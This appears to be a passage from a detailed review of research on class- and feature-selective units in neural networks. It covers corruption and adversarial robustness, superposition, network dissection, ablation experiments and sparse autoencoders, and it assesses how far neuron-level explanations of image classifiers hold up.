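Natural corruptions such as blur, noise and fog do not depend on the network being tested. Leavitt and Morcos used two standard sets of corrupted test images, Tiny ImageNet-C with 15 types of corruption and CIFAR-10-C with 19. Mean accuracy over all the types measures average-case robustness.

In the worst case, an attacker who can inspect the network computes the small change that does the most damage. Gradient-based attacks do this by running training in reverse, adjusting the pixels to raise the loss instead of adjusting the weights to lower it. A common version repeats one step many times:

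new image = clip(image + step size × sign(∂loss/∂image))

The attacker brightens or darkens each pixel according to the sign, and the clipping keeps every pixel within a set distance of its original value, typically 2 of the 255 brightness levels. People can hardly see a change that small.

Such small changes can fool a network because their effects add up. A Tiny ImageNet picture has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 pixel values. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of these values, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and each pixel value can change by 2/255. Changes with random signs mostly cancel and typically shift the score by about 0.009. An attack that matches the sign of each change to its weight shifts the score by about 0.96, over 100 times as much. A network can therefore be robust to random noise but vulnerable to a much fainter attack.

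### One penalty, two opposite effects

Penalizing selectivity raised ResNet18's mean accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet from 13.5% to 17%, and it helped on all 15 types of corruption. It helped ResNet50 on 14 of the 15 types and ResNet20 on 14 of the 19 in CIFAR-10-C. Rewarding selectivity made networks more vulnerable to corruption.

Leavitt and Morcos found that differences in clean accuracy don't explain the gain. A mild penalty also improved ResNet18's accuracy on clean images, but by at most 2 points, and a proportional rise on corrupted images would have taken accuracy there from 13.5% to only about 14.0%. The benefit is still modest, because the penalty recovers only 3.5 of the roughly 38 percentage points that the ordinary network loses to corruption.

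Leavitt and Morcos also ran the experiment in reverse, training networks for robustness and then measuring their selectivity. They used AugMix, which blends several randomly distorted copies of each training image and trains the network to classify them consistently. Networks trained this way became less selective. This supports a link between low selectivity and robustness to corruption, but AugMix changes much else about training, so the drop in selectivity may be a side effect that contributes little to the robustness.

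The pattern reversed under several gradient-based attacks, where networks with less selectivity were more vulnerable than networks with more. The strong penalties in the early-training experiments may have done harm simply by disrupting learning, but general disruption would probably make a network worse on both kinds of altered image, so it is unlikely to explain this reversal.

### Why the two kinds of robustness might trade off

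The proposed explanation is based on a layer's dimensionality, the number of independent directions needed to account for most of the variation in its activations. The activations of ten units have ten dimensions if the units vary independently, but only one if they always rise and fall together. Leavitt and Morcos found that early layers have more dimensions in less selective networks, and that attacked images raise the dimensionality of early layers more than corrupted images do. An attack seems to push activations in directions in which they vary little for ordinary images, and a less selective network has more of these directions available.

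Leavitt and Morcos also measured each unit's gradient with respect to the input, which shows how much the unit's activation changes when the pixels change slightly. In highly selective networks, this gradient varied more from image to image and from unit to unit. In less selective networks it was more uniform, so more units contributed to the response to any given image. They concluded that less selective networks therefore have a larger attack surface.

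Using many units to detect a class could help with corruption. Suppose 16 units each add 1 to the score for "cat", and a corruption adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each unit. The total signal is 16, but the total noise is only 8 because independent errors partly cancel. With a single unit, the signal would be 1 and the noise 2. But an attack doesn't produce independent errors. If it lowers all 16 units by 1, the whole signal disappears, as it would with one unit.

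Spreading the evidence therefore protects against corruption but not against attacks. It makes attacks *easier* only if the same small change in the pixels also moves more evidence in a less selective network, relative to the margin by which the correct class leads. This is plausible because, when a feature map is active at only a few positions on pictures of dogs, an attack can alter it only through those positions or by making changes large enough to activate others.

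The gradient measurements don't establish this step. An attacker computes a new gradient for every image, so variation between images doesn't by itself make an attack harder. Leavitt and Morcos also measured dimensionality and gradients in networks that differed in selectivity. They did not vary either property while holding selectivity constant, so both could be by-products of whatever causes the trade-off.

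### Robustness from features with one meaning

*Beyond Interpretability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion about damaged images. It found that monosemantic features were more robust than ordinary ones.

The researchers first trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100 without labels, using contrastive learning. They used two methods to get monosemantic features. Non-negative contrastive learning (NCL) adds a ReLU to the network's final features during this training, so most of them are zero for any one image. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network, trained afterwards, that re-encodes the features as 2,048 new ones, of which only 256 are active at a time. In both cases, they then froze the features and trained a linear classifier on top.

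| Accuracy on ImageNet-100 (%) | Ordinary features | SAE | NCL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean images | 66.8 | 66.1 | 66.8 |
| Strong Gaussian noise | 28.9 | 30.7 | 33.3 |
| Natural corruptions | 31.7 | 32.5 | 33.6 |
| Sketches of the same classes | 23.5 | 24.4 | 25.2 |
| Clean images, 90% of training labels wrong | 34.5 | 45.7 | 48.1 |

In the first four rows, the classifier learned from clean images with correct labels. The gains on corrupted images and sketches are at most 2 points. NCL's gain under strong noise is larger and can't come from better clean accuracy, because the two clean scores are the same.

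The largest gain is with wrong labels, but these are errors in training, not altered test images. Learning is still possible because the researchers spread the errors evenly, so each class keeps a tenth of its correct labels while any particular wrong label makes up less than 1%. A classifier that avoids fitting the individual errors will find the right answer, and sparse features may make the errors harder to fit. Consistent with this, when the whole network was fine-tuned on a tenth of the training images, a non-negative version had lower training accuracy than the ordinary one but was 3.9 points more accurate on validation images.

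Zhang and colleagues measured how close a feature is to having a single meaning by the share of the images activating it that belong to their most common class. On ImageNet-100, this share averaged 1.0% for ordinary features, 7.2% for the SAE and 12.3% for NCL, so even NCL's features are far from responding to only one class. With 100 classes, 1.0% is exactly chance level. Ordinary features can be negative and are rarely exactly zero, so almost every image probably counts as activating every feature, regardless of which classes the feature prefers. Part of the measured improvement may therefore reflect that SAE and NCL features are zero more often.

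Sparsity may also explain why the two studies' results on corruption differ. Both of Zhang and colleagues' methods set many weak activations to zero, which can remove some noise before it reaches the classifier. By contrast, most units in the ResNet20 networks trained with the selectivity reward became more selective for one class but still responded to the others.

The studies also changed different parts of the network. Leavitt and Morcos's regularizer acted on the convolutional layers of networks trained with labels, whereas Zhang and colleagues changed the features that feed directly into the classifier. Both results can be right, but together they show that class-specific features neither always help nor always hurt on corrupted images.

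### A theoretical argument that depends on scale

Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for the advantage under label noise. Their example has two properties, x₁ and x₂, and the class depends on which is larger. A monosemantic feature stores x₁ alone, while a polysemantic one stores x₁ − x₂. They score how well each feature separates the two classes with

J = |difference between the class means| / (σ₀σ₁)

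Here σ₀ and σ₁ are the feature's standard deviations within each class. With correct labels, J is 10.2 for the polysemantic feature and 6.2 for the monosemantic one, as expected, since the polysemantic feature contains the comparison that defines the classes. As the share of wrong labels grows, the polysemantic feature's J falls faster, and once a quarter of the labels are wrong, the monosemantic feature has the higher J.

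But J depends on the units of measurement. Halving a feature's activations halves the difference between the means and divides σ₀σ₁ by four, so J doubles, although a linear classifier could undo the change by doubling a weight. The d-prime measure used earlier doesn't depend on units. With a quarter of the labels wrong, d-prime is about 0.88 for the polysemantic feature and 0.65 for the monosemantic one, and the polysemantic feature has the higher d-prime at every error rate below one half. The theorem therefore gives little support to the claim.

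Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers on a larger artificial problem with 40 properties and 20 dimensions, where the monosemantic features did better under both wrong labels and noisy inputs. They then examined the classifier trained on ordinary features with 90% wrong labels. The most heavily weighted feature for boathouses, its most accurate class, responded to images of one class, while the one for jeans, its least accurate, responded to a mixture of classes. In general, correctly classified images had more class-consistent top features, though such images may simply be easier to classify.

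### Overlapping features and attacks

Research on attacks has focused on superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, which is called interference. If a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, an attacker who can change each feature's input by at most 0.2 can raise that feature's activation by 0.2 through its own input and by another 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.0 through the others, for a total of 1.2. Ordinary images rarely activate so many features at once, so the overlap does little harm on average.

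Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small artificial networks that represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. When the features were active less often, the networks represented more of them and mostly became more vulnerable to attack. The exception was a dip in vulnerability when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Training on attacked examples reduced superposition.

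Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition directly in a full image classifier, so they trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 networks with different levels of robustness to attack. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis read this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that training against attacks makes a network discard fine detail, which would leave simpler activations that are easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlap.

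Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for a network to be vulnerable. In their artificial task, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed when the network had one dimension per class, and attacks succeeded more often as the number of classes per dimension grew. They then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output. An attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for horses and raised it for ships, in line with the overlaps between the class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between these side effects and the overlaps was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

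These correlations show that interference shapes an attack, but they do not measure how much of the network's vulnerability interference causes. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the transformer analysis covers overlaps between classes at the output and does not recover the features in intermediate layers.

This work may support the attack half of Leavitt and Morcos's trade-off, since more selective networks might have less superposition. However, units can be unselective without superposition. If one unit stores a + b and another stores a − b, neither unit has a single meaning, yet the directions for a and b are at right angles and don't interfere. A penalty on selectivity could produce units like these, so the selectivity of ResNet18's units doesn't establish whether the penalty increased superposition.

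The findings on dimensionality also seem to conflict. In Leavitt and Morcos's networks, greater vulnerability to attack was associated with more dimensions in the early layers. When Stevinson and colleagues used stronger weight penalties to reduce a transformer's effective dimensionality from 29 to 6, the correlation between attacks and class overlaps rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The difference in layer may explain the conflict, since extra dimensions near the input could give an attack more ways to disturb the network, while extra dimensions near the output let the classes overlap less.

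## Units selective for a visual feature rather than a class

Most experiments on selective units score them by the dataset's class labels, which may be the wrong thing to look for, because much of what a classifier has to detect is not a class. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) describe a unit that detects bicycle wheels in a network trained to classify objects, and another that detects table lamps in a network trained to classify places. A third unit detects people in a network that learned to generate video without labels.

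Suppose a wheel detector outputs 1 for every image that contains a wheel and 0 for every other image. If four of a dataset's ten classes are wheeled vehicles and the other six are animals, the detector's selectivity index is (1 − 1/3)/(1 + 1/3) = 0.5. Relabeling the same images can change the index even though the detector stays the same. The index rises to 1 if the labels are "vehicle" and "animal", and falls to 0 if they are "day" and "night" and wheels are equally common in both.

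An edge detector would score low on class selectivity with almost any set of labels. Edges at most angles occur in photographs of nearly everything, so the detector's average activation will be similar across classes, even if many units in later layers depend on it.

Morcos and colleagues wrote that their results might extend to feature selectivity, because a class can be seen as a very abstract feature, but they did not test this. The later training experiments don't settle the question either, because a unit that responds only to edges at one angle has a class selectivity index of 0 if that angle is equally common in every class. The ResNet20 that classified images well with a mean index of about 0.01 may still have had many edge detectors.

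### Units selective for the angle of an edge

Orientation is a convenient feature to test because an experimenter can control it exactly. The experimenter presents bars or stripes at a series of angles θ and records the unit's response R(θ) to each. One common index in neuroscience is

orientation selectivity = |Σ R(θ) e^(2iθ)| / Σ R(θ)

The formula, which doesn't use class labels, treats each response as an arrow of length R(θ) pointing in the direction 2θ. It doubles the angle because a bar looks the same after a 180-degree turn. If a unit responds equally to evenly spaced angles, the arrows cancel and the index is 0. If it responds to only one angle, the index is 1. A unit with responses of 6, 2, 0 and 2 at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees scores 6/10, or 0.6.

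In 2018, Ukita studied orientation selectivity in convolutional networks. According to Leavitt and Morcos, the study found that orientation selectivity in individual units correlated with generalization, and that ablating highly selective units lowered accuracy more than ablating less selective ones. Amjad and colleagues add that Ukita found orientation-selective filters at different depths, but the difference in harm from ablation appeared only in the shallow layers. Ablating filters in deeper layers had little overall effect.

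This is nearly the reverse of the 2018 finding on CIFAR-10 that ablating the more class-selective feature maps in the early layers did less damage. The two results are compatible. A first-layer filter for vertical edges can contribute to later detectors for tree trunks, table legs and door frames, so losing it may affect many classes. One that strongly prefers a single class probably responds to something narrower, such as the blue of the sky behind airplanes, and fewer later detectors would depend on it.

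The ablation result is better evidence than the correlation with generalization, which could arise because good training produces both sharper edge detectors and higher accuracy. But the ablation comparison is still imperfect, because a filter that isn't selective for orientation may be selective for something else, such as a colour. It may also hardly respond to anything, in which case removing it does little harm whatever its selectivity. Comparing selective filters with equally active unselective ones would remove this second problem.

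The result for deeper layers is harder to interpret. If ablating any single filter there barely changes accuracy, the experiment can't rank the filters by importance. Bars and stripes may also be poor test images for deep layers, whose units tend to respond to more complicated patterns. Leavitt and Morcos accept that Ukita's study shows that some types of selectivity are important, but stress that an edge's angle is far less abstract than a class.

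### Curves and other shared features

*'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* tested an image classifier with stimuli from recordings in V4, an area partway along the brain's visual pathway. Neuroscientists had developed a model of V4 cells based on the curvature of an object's outline, and it also described some of the network's units well. These units kept their preferences when the shape moved, as V4 cells do.

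However, the best natural images excited these units more than the simple shapes did, and a visualization method predicted that the units would be selective for a range of complex natural images. "Curve detector" may therefore describe only part of what they respond to. The comparison with V4 covers only the units' responses, so it doesn't establish how much the classifier depends on them.

A feature that several objects share could help a network generalize by letting it apply what it has learned about one object to another. Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, suggest that networks recognize objects at unfamiliar angles through neurons tuned to features common to familiar and unfamiliar objects, and they present supporting data. Training on more familiar objects improved this ability, but only for orientations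 that were two-dimensional rotations of familiar ones. If this explanation is right, a low class selectivity index could be a sign that a unit is useful, because a feature specific to one object can't carry over to others.

The lesion experiments on face-selective units are more direct causal evidence, since those units respond to a feature that is not an ImageNet class. Prince and colleagues' main result was that classes lost more accuracy if they had activated the removed units more strongly. They also checked whether this result depended on how they chose the units. The correlation between activation and change in accuracy was −0.61 both with their original statistical test and when they instead used a response ratio of two to one. It was −0.54 when they removed only the most face-selective 1% of units in each layer, and −0.60 when they removed face-selective units from the sixth layer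 alone.

Silencing the face-selective units in the first five layers strongly reduced the sixth layer's response to pictures of faces, compared with its response to other categories. Face-selective units in lower layers therefore help to produce the response to faces higher up. An early edge detector would be important if later layers depended on it in this way, but the experiment silenced whole groups of units, so it provides little evidence about any single unit.

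### Do networks with more concept detectors generalize better?

Bau and colleagues measured the variety of features in a layer by counting the distinct labelled concepts that its units match. Each unit counts only for its best-matching concept, and ten units that match "dog" add one to the total. In AlexNet, the lowest layers mainly detected colours and textures, while the last convolutional layer had more detectors for objects and parts. A version trained to classify scenes developed more of these object and part detectors than one trained to classify objects.

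Networks with more concept detectors also did better on another task. Feature-selective units may help a network generalize, but network size could also explain this result. Deeper and wider networks tend to have more concept detectors. For example, a layer with 512 units has twice as many chances to match a new concept as a layer with 256. Larger networks may also learn more useful features for reasons unrelated to single units.

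Network size can't account for every difference in the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues also examined ten networks that learned without human labels, for example by colouring black-and-white pictures or predicting the sounds that go with a scene. All ten used AlexNet or a close variant, yet the variety of concepts they detected depended on the training task. But the training task also affects what else a network learns, so comparing these networks can't isolate the contribution of concept detectors either.

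A better test changes the number of detectors without changing what the layer represents. Bau and colleagues did this with the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places. They applied a random rotation to the layer's activations, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, and smaller rotations removed fewer of them.

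The rotation didn't remove any information. If the rest of the network first applies the reverse rotation, it receives exactly the original activations and gives exactly the original answers. The same is true for a new task if a linear classifier reads the layer. A set of weights w on the original units gives the same score as the rotated weights Qw on the rotated units:

(Qw) · (Qf) = w · f

Rotation also leaves the length of the weight vector w unchanged, so a penalty on the squared weights would not favour the original layer over the rotated one. A network can therefore lose four-fifths of its unique detectors without losing accuracy on either task. Bau and colleagues concluded that a network does not need interpretable units to tell classes apart.

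That conclusion is only about whether features line up with single units, so the network may still need the features themselves. After the rotation, a direction for "bed" still exists, but it is spread across many units. Removing that direction might well make the network worse at recognizing bedrooms. The number of concept detectors could therefore correlate with performance on another task only because it roughly indicates how many useful features a network has learned.

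The rotation result also gives one reason to study single units. Rotating the axes of activation space greatly reduced the number of detectors, which means that training had aligned recognizable concepts with units far more often than chance would. If such concepts lay along most directions, the rotation would have replaced one set of detectors with another of about the same size.

The count is least reliable in the early layers, where Ukita's results suggest that feature selectivity matters most. Bau and colleagues took units that people could interpret and asked raters whether a description fitted most of the image patches that strongly activated each unit. In the first layer, raters accepted 37% of the method's descriptions and 82% of those written by other people. In the fifth, the figures were 71% and 91%. The labelled images cover scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours,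 but have no category for edges at particular angles. The method labelled one fourth-layer unit "crosswalk", while a person described it as "horizontal lines".

### Restoring neurons that respond to speckle

If feature-selective units are important, correcting the ones that respond to a particular kind of image damage might repair a network's output. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* tested this in SARMAE, a transformer trained on radar images of the Earth. SARMAE receives part of an image, here 49 of 196 patches, and reconstructs the rest instead of classifying the image.

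Speckle multiplies the true brightness of each point in a radar image instead of adding to it:

I = R × S

R is the true reflectivity of the scene, I is the recorded intensity and S is a random factor with an average of 1. The researchers made artificial scenes of edges, stripes and blocks, so they knew R exactly and could compare the model's activations on clean and speckled versions of the same scene.

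Researchers found 38 neurons that responded more strongly to speckle than to the most similar alternative pattern. At fine grain, 37 of these responded mainly to the skewed distribution of brightness values that speckle produces. They still responded when the researchers gave those values to a pattern with a different spatial arrangement. Of the 38 neurons, 36 remained selective when most of the image was hidden.

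The researchers then ran the model on speckled images but replaced the activations of chosen neurons with their values on the clean versions. They scored each reconstruction by its correlation with the true scene, and calculated

recovery = (restored score − speckled score) / (clean score − speckled score)

For example, if speckle lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.5 and a restoration raises it to 0.62, recovery is 40%. Restoring the 36 speckle-selective neurons made the reconstructions slightly worse, with a recovery of −2.5%. Restoring 64 other neurons in the first layer, about 2% of that layer, gave a recovery of 44.1% on new scenes.

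The researchers chose the 64 neurons by multiplying each neuron's change in activation by the gradient of the reconstruction score, much as engineers estimate a unit's importance for pruning. When they instead restored the 64 neurons in the same layer whose activations changed most under speckle, they recovered 29.1%. Three random sets recovered between 0.2% and 5.1%.

Most of the speckle-selective neurons were in later layers, and restoration worked best in the first, so part of the difference between the two methods could come from depth. Depth can't explain all of it, because in a comparison within deeper layers, using equal numbers of neurons, the gradient method recovered 18.8% and the selectivity method −3.1%.

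The 64 neurons carried information about the scene. Replacing their activations with clean ones from a *different* scene of the same type, with the size of the change matched, made reconstruction worse (a recovery of −20.2%). The neurons also mattered for clean images without speckle, where clamping them to their means lowered the correlation by 0.042, far more than clamping any of six control sets did.

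To check whether the repair worked through the speckle-selective neurons, the researchers held those 36 neurons at their speckled values and restored the other 64. The model kept 96.5% of the improvement, so the speckle-selective neurons don't have to change for the repair to work. The model may still use them, because holding a neuron at its speckled value keeps its contribution to later layers, whereas ablation would remove it.

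The slight harm from restoring the selective neurons may arise because the model uses them to estimate how noisy an image is. Restoring them would then indicate a clean image while the other activations still carried speckle. Either way, the experiment is only weak evidence against the importance of edge or wheel detectors, because those respond to content a network has to recognize rather than to noise it has to disregard. The 64 useful neurons may also be selective for features of the scene.

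The repair also transferred poorly to land-cover classification using the model's features. Restoring the 64 neurons did not clearly improve the results, and only restoring the entire first layer did.

### Linguistic features in language models

Evidence from language models is also mixed. In 2019, Dalvi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict linguistic properties from the neurons of language and translation models, then ranked the neurons by the classifier's weights. According to Amjad and colleagues, a few neurons represented some properties, while others were spread across many neurons. Ablating the top-ranked neurons harmed the labelling of parts of speech and meanings more than ablating the same share of low-ranked ones. In the same year, Donnelly and Roegiest tested the "sentiment neuron", a well-known unit that tracks whether a text is positive or negative. Leavitt and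 Morcos report that ablating it had equivocal effects on performance, and they find the two results hard to reconcile. Redundancy may explain much of the difference, since Donnelly and Roegiest removed only one neuron while Dalvi and colleagues removed many. Dalvi and colleagues also tested tasks closely related to the linguistic properties they had used to select neurons, which makes a large effect less surprising.

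## What the results mean for explaining networks neuron by neuron

Image classifiers raise the same problem as the sentiment neuron, because a unit can clearly respond to something without clearly mattering for it. People who explain a classifier neuron by neuron usually rely on a chain of three claims, shown here for a unit that seems to detect beds:

1. The unit responds to beds.
2. So the network uses the unit to recognize beds, or scenes that contain them.
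3. So describing the units explains how the network classifies images.

Each claim needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | How it can be false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The unit responds to beds | Its activation on many images, with and without beds | It responds to sofas too, or only to beds with white sheets |
| The network uses it to recognize beds | Ablation measured class by class, and the weights leading out of the unit | Later layers ignore it, or other units carry the same information |
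| Describing the units explains the network | Correct predictions about new images and about edited networks | The units with good descriptions are few or unusual |

A unit's effect on the next layer depends on its outgoing weights as well as its activation. If the activation is a and the outgoing weights are the list w, clamping the unit to zero changes the next layer's inputs by −aw. A description such as "responds to beds" covers only a. A unit that fired on every bed and nothing else could still be removed without changing anything if its outgoing weights were all zero.

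### Does the description fit the unit?

Activation maximization produces the best-known evidence about what a unit responds to, in the form of a picture. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes this method as reducing the whole network to one causal path, from the input image to the chosen unit. The picture leaves out everything between the unit and the output, so it can't show what the network does with the unit's response.

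Even when a few striking images are used only to show what a unit responds to, they can fit the wrong description. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit fires on the dogs and the cat, so the right description is "pet". A score that tests only whether the images that make the unit fire fit the description can rate "animal" as perfect, and one that tests only whether the images that fit the description make the unit fire can do the same for "dog". Overlap accounts for both kinds of mistake, and gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

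Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests of scoring methods. One test randomly removes half of a concept's labels. The other randomly adds as many wrong labels as there are correct ones. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 methods passed both tests, including overlap and the correlation between activation and concept. Checking only a unit's top images failed, because wrong labels on other images don't affect the result.

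The difference between a unit's average activation with and without the concept also failed, because removing half the labels of a rare concept barely changes it. The selectivity index is based on the same difference, so on a dataset with many classes it would support calling a unit a black-cat detector even if the unit responded just as strongly to a separate class of other cats.

Another way to check a description is to generate new images from it and see whether the unit fires. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this with a text-to-image model in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, counting a unit as firing if its activation was in the range of its top 1% on ordinary images. The images that most activated one unit had suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The unit fired for 26% of the generated images of beards and 98% of those of curly coats.

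In a ResNet-50, units fired on an average of 86% of the images generated from their descriptions, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. Part of the gain comes from skipping units without a clear preference and discarding descriptions that scored below average. Without the verification step, the average was 73%.

Oikarinen and colleagues warn that scores based on generated images favour descriptions that are too narrow. For example, a cat unit fires on pictures of black cats, so "black cat" would pass as easily as "cat". Researchers therefore also need to look for other things that make the unit fire.

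The location of a response can also be misleading, especially in transformers, which mix information from the whole image. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found that the image patches that caused a feature to fire were often not the ones where it was most active. One feature could have been mistaken for an open-mouth detector, but it also needed eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better description.

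### The sceptical case

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos argue that researchers rely too much on intuition. They warn against assuming that a picture of a unit is representative, that the unit has its own bounded function, and that it is typical of the network. These assumptions correspond closely to the three claims about beds, and a vivid picture can make all three seem true at once.

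Earlier experiments give reasons to doubt each assumption. The images that most activated AlexNet's Monarch butterfly unit were a misleading guide to its responses. Removing a selective unit often does little harm, and a network can classify small photographs well with hardly any class selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that studying class selectivity in single neurons "may be a red herring" and recommend studying patterns across many neurons.

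They compare this work with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly matter most to a network's answer. A 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues found that several kinds of saliency map hardly changed when the network's weights were replaced with random ones. These maps also looked much like the output of a simple edge detector. The maps had seemed convincing because people expect edges to matter, and nobody had compared them with a suitable baseline.

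As a remedy, Leavitt and Morcos propose that researchers turn claims about units into predictions that could fail. They start with the claim that feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of a network, which is too vague to test. The prediction that such neurons exist is testable, but finding them reveals little about what they do. A better prediction is that ablating them will reduce accuracy, because it concerns cause and effect.

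Neuron-by-neuron explanations are strongest when they specify the feature, the relevant images and a rival explanation. For example, if a network relies on single curve-selective neurons, ablating one should lower accuracy on images with curves, and ablating more selective neurons should lower it further. If the network relies more on curve information spread over many neurons, removing a curve-selective direction in activation space should lower that accuracy more than removing any single neuron.

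This standard is much better than judging by pictures, but it has problems. Redundant curve neurons could each fail the test when tested alone. Comparing neurons with directions is also uneven, because a single neuron is a direction, so a search over all directions can always do at least as much damage. Leavitt and Morcos also present ablation as a test of whether selectivity is necessary, though they argue in the same paper that ablation can't show whether a network needs to learn selectivity.

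### The case for studying units

Zhou and colleagues call understanding individual units "necessary and meaningful", because removing one can badly damage accuracy on particular classes. They disagree with the sceptics partly about what an explanation should cover. Someone who wants to know why a network recognizes bedrooms can learn something from a unit even if removing it hardly changes the average accuracy over 365 scene classes.

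Bau and colleagues make a similar argument for small groups of units. They also tested a network that generates pictures of church scenes. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees cut the area covered by trees by 53.3% and left the buildings intact. Switching on 20 door units added doors to walls, but almost never to the sky or to trees.

They chose these units by what the units matched, not by the damage their removal caused, so the experiment tests whether a good description of a unit predicts a causal role. Leavitt and Morcos praise earlier work with this method as an example of a strong hypothesis. That work transfers only partly to classifiers, because a generator's units act before the picture exists. A tree unit in a generator helps to draw the tree, but a classifier can detect a tree without using that information to choose a class.

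In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defend a different kind of unit-level research. They study features, such as curves or floppy ears, and circuits, which are sets of features together with the weights between them. Evidence that class selectivity is unimportant doesn't count directly against this work, since a curve detector may have almost no class selectivity.

Their most detailed example is a family of curve detectors in InceptionV1, the network also known as GoogLeNet. They give seven arguments that these units detect curves. Four concern the response:

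- Activation maximization produces curves.
- The photographs that activate a unit most contain curves at the expected angle.
- Artificial curves activate the unit, while straight lines and sharp corners don't do so strongly.
- When a curve rotates, one detector gradually stops firing and the detector for the next angle takes over.

The other three concern the weights. The incoming weights combine simpler line and curve detectors along the path of a curve. The outgoing weights connect to units that detect circles, spirals and other curved shapes. Finally, the researchers set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, using only their understanding of how it works, and the result behaved much like the original.

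This is unusually good evidence about what a unit responds to and how the response arises. The outgoing weights also show that the next layer receives the curve signal. But the evidence doesn't measure how much the final answer depends on the curve detectors, and rebuilding one family of units is far from explaining a whole classifier. Olah and colleagues say that statements about circuits are much narrower than statements about a model's behaviour, but they hope researchers can eventually combine many circuit statements. By their standard for success, someone who understands a circuit can predict what editing its weights will change.

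Recent causal tests give mixed evidence on whether a unit's selectivity shows what it does in the network. Ji and colleagues removed a ResNet-50 unit that responds mainly to cats' eyes, and accuracy fell mostly on cats and related animals. But in the radar model of *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, the neurons most selective for speckle were not the ones whose repair restored the scene. Repairing the 64 useful neurons also recovered 32.7% of the loss when the researchers replaced speckle with a symmetric noise texture, so their usefulness wasn't specific to speckle.

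That study also traced part of the route from those 64 neurons to the output, information that a selectivity score doesn't provide. Holding the value signals of three attention heads at their noisy levels removed 37.4% of the improvement.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

Many units have no single good description. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that these share. Polysemantic units like this one make circuits much harder to understand. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, a single weight represents 25 possible connections between meanings.

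Superposition may explain why such units exist. In one layer of InceptionV1, a unit detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car signal over several units that mostly detect dogs, rather than having an equivalent car unit. Olah and colleagues suggest that this saves units and causes little confusion because cars and dogs seldom appear together.

Suppose a car adds 0.2 to each of 25 dog units. A later layer can recover the car signal by multiplying each unit's activation by 0.2 and adding up the results:

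25 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1

A dog that fully activates two of the units gives a car reading of only 0.4, so the later layer can distinguish cars from dogs. But no unit looks like a car detector, since each responds five times as strongly to one kind of dog as to cars. Ablating one unit removes just 4% of the car signal. A researcher who examined the units one at a time would probably conclude that the layer doesn't represent cars.

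The car signal does have a simple description as a direction, the weighted sum of all 25 units. A layer with n units can hold only n directions at exact right angles, but exponentially many at *nearly* right angles. This led to the hypothesis that models contain many more features than neurons, which *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents as an answer to the limits of neuron-by-neuron methods. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), researchers now use "feature" for single neurons, directions, elements found by sparse autoencoders and parts of circuits. Researchers who agree that features matter can therefore still disagree about whether neurons do.

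### The same gap for directions

Moving from units to directions doesn't close the gap between responding to something and mattering for it. If x is the list of a layer's activations, d is a direction of length 1 and W holds the weights to the next layer, removing the direction changes the next layer's inputs by

−(d · x) W d

The first factor, d · x, is how strongly the direction responds to the image, and the second, W d, is how strongly the direction affects the next layer. A researcher can train a linear classifier to find a direction that separates beds from everything else, but this only shows that d · x is high for beds. If W d is zero, the network doesn't use that direction. There are also far more directions than units to search, so it is easier to find a direction that fits a concept by chance.

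The features that sparse autoencoders find have the same problem. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) examined eight features of a classifier that recognizes 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. For three of them, the top 50 image patches all showed a single family, such as the Boeing 747. Yet setting any one of the eight to zero across the whole image never changed the classifier's answer. Blurring the area around a feature's strongest response changed 22% of answers, compared with 4.5% for a random area, but blurring also removes everything else in that area. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results, with features that could be reliably found and manipulated in several vision tasks. However, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*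 (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that on language models, autoencoders whose directions had to stay near random starting values did about as well as fully trained ones. The constrained autoencoders scored 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts and 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability. The constraint was loose, and with completely random directions the editing score fell to about 0.6, so training does help. But a clear description and a successful edit don't prove that the autoencoder has found a feature the model uses.

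### Checking the claim that unit 115 detects beds

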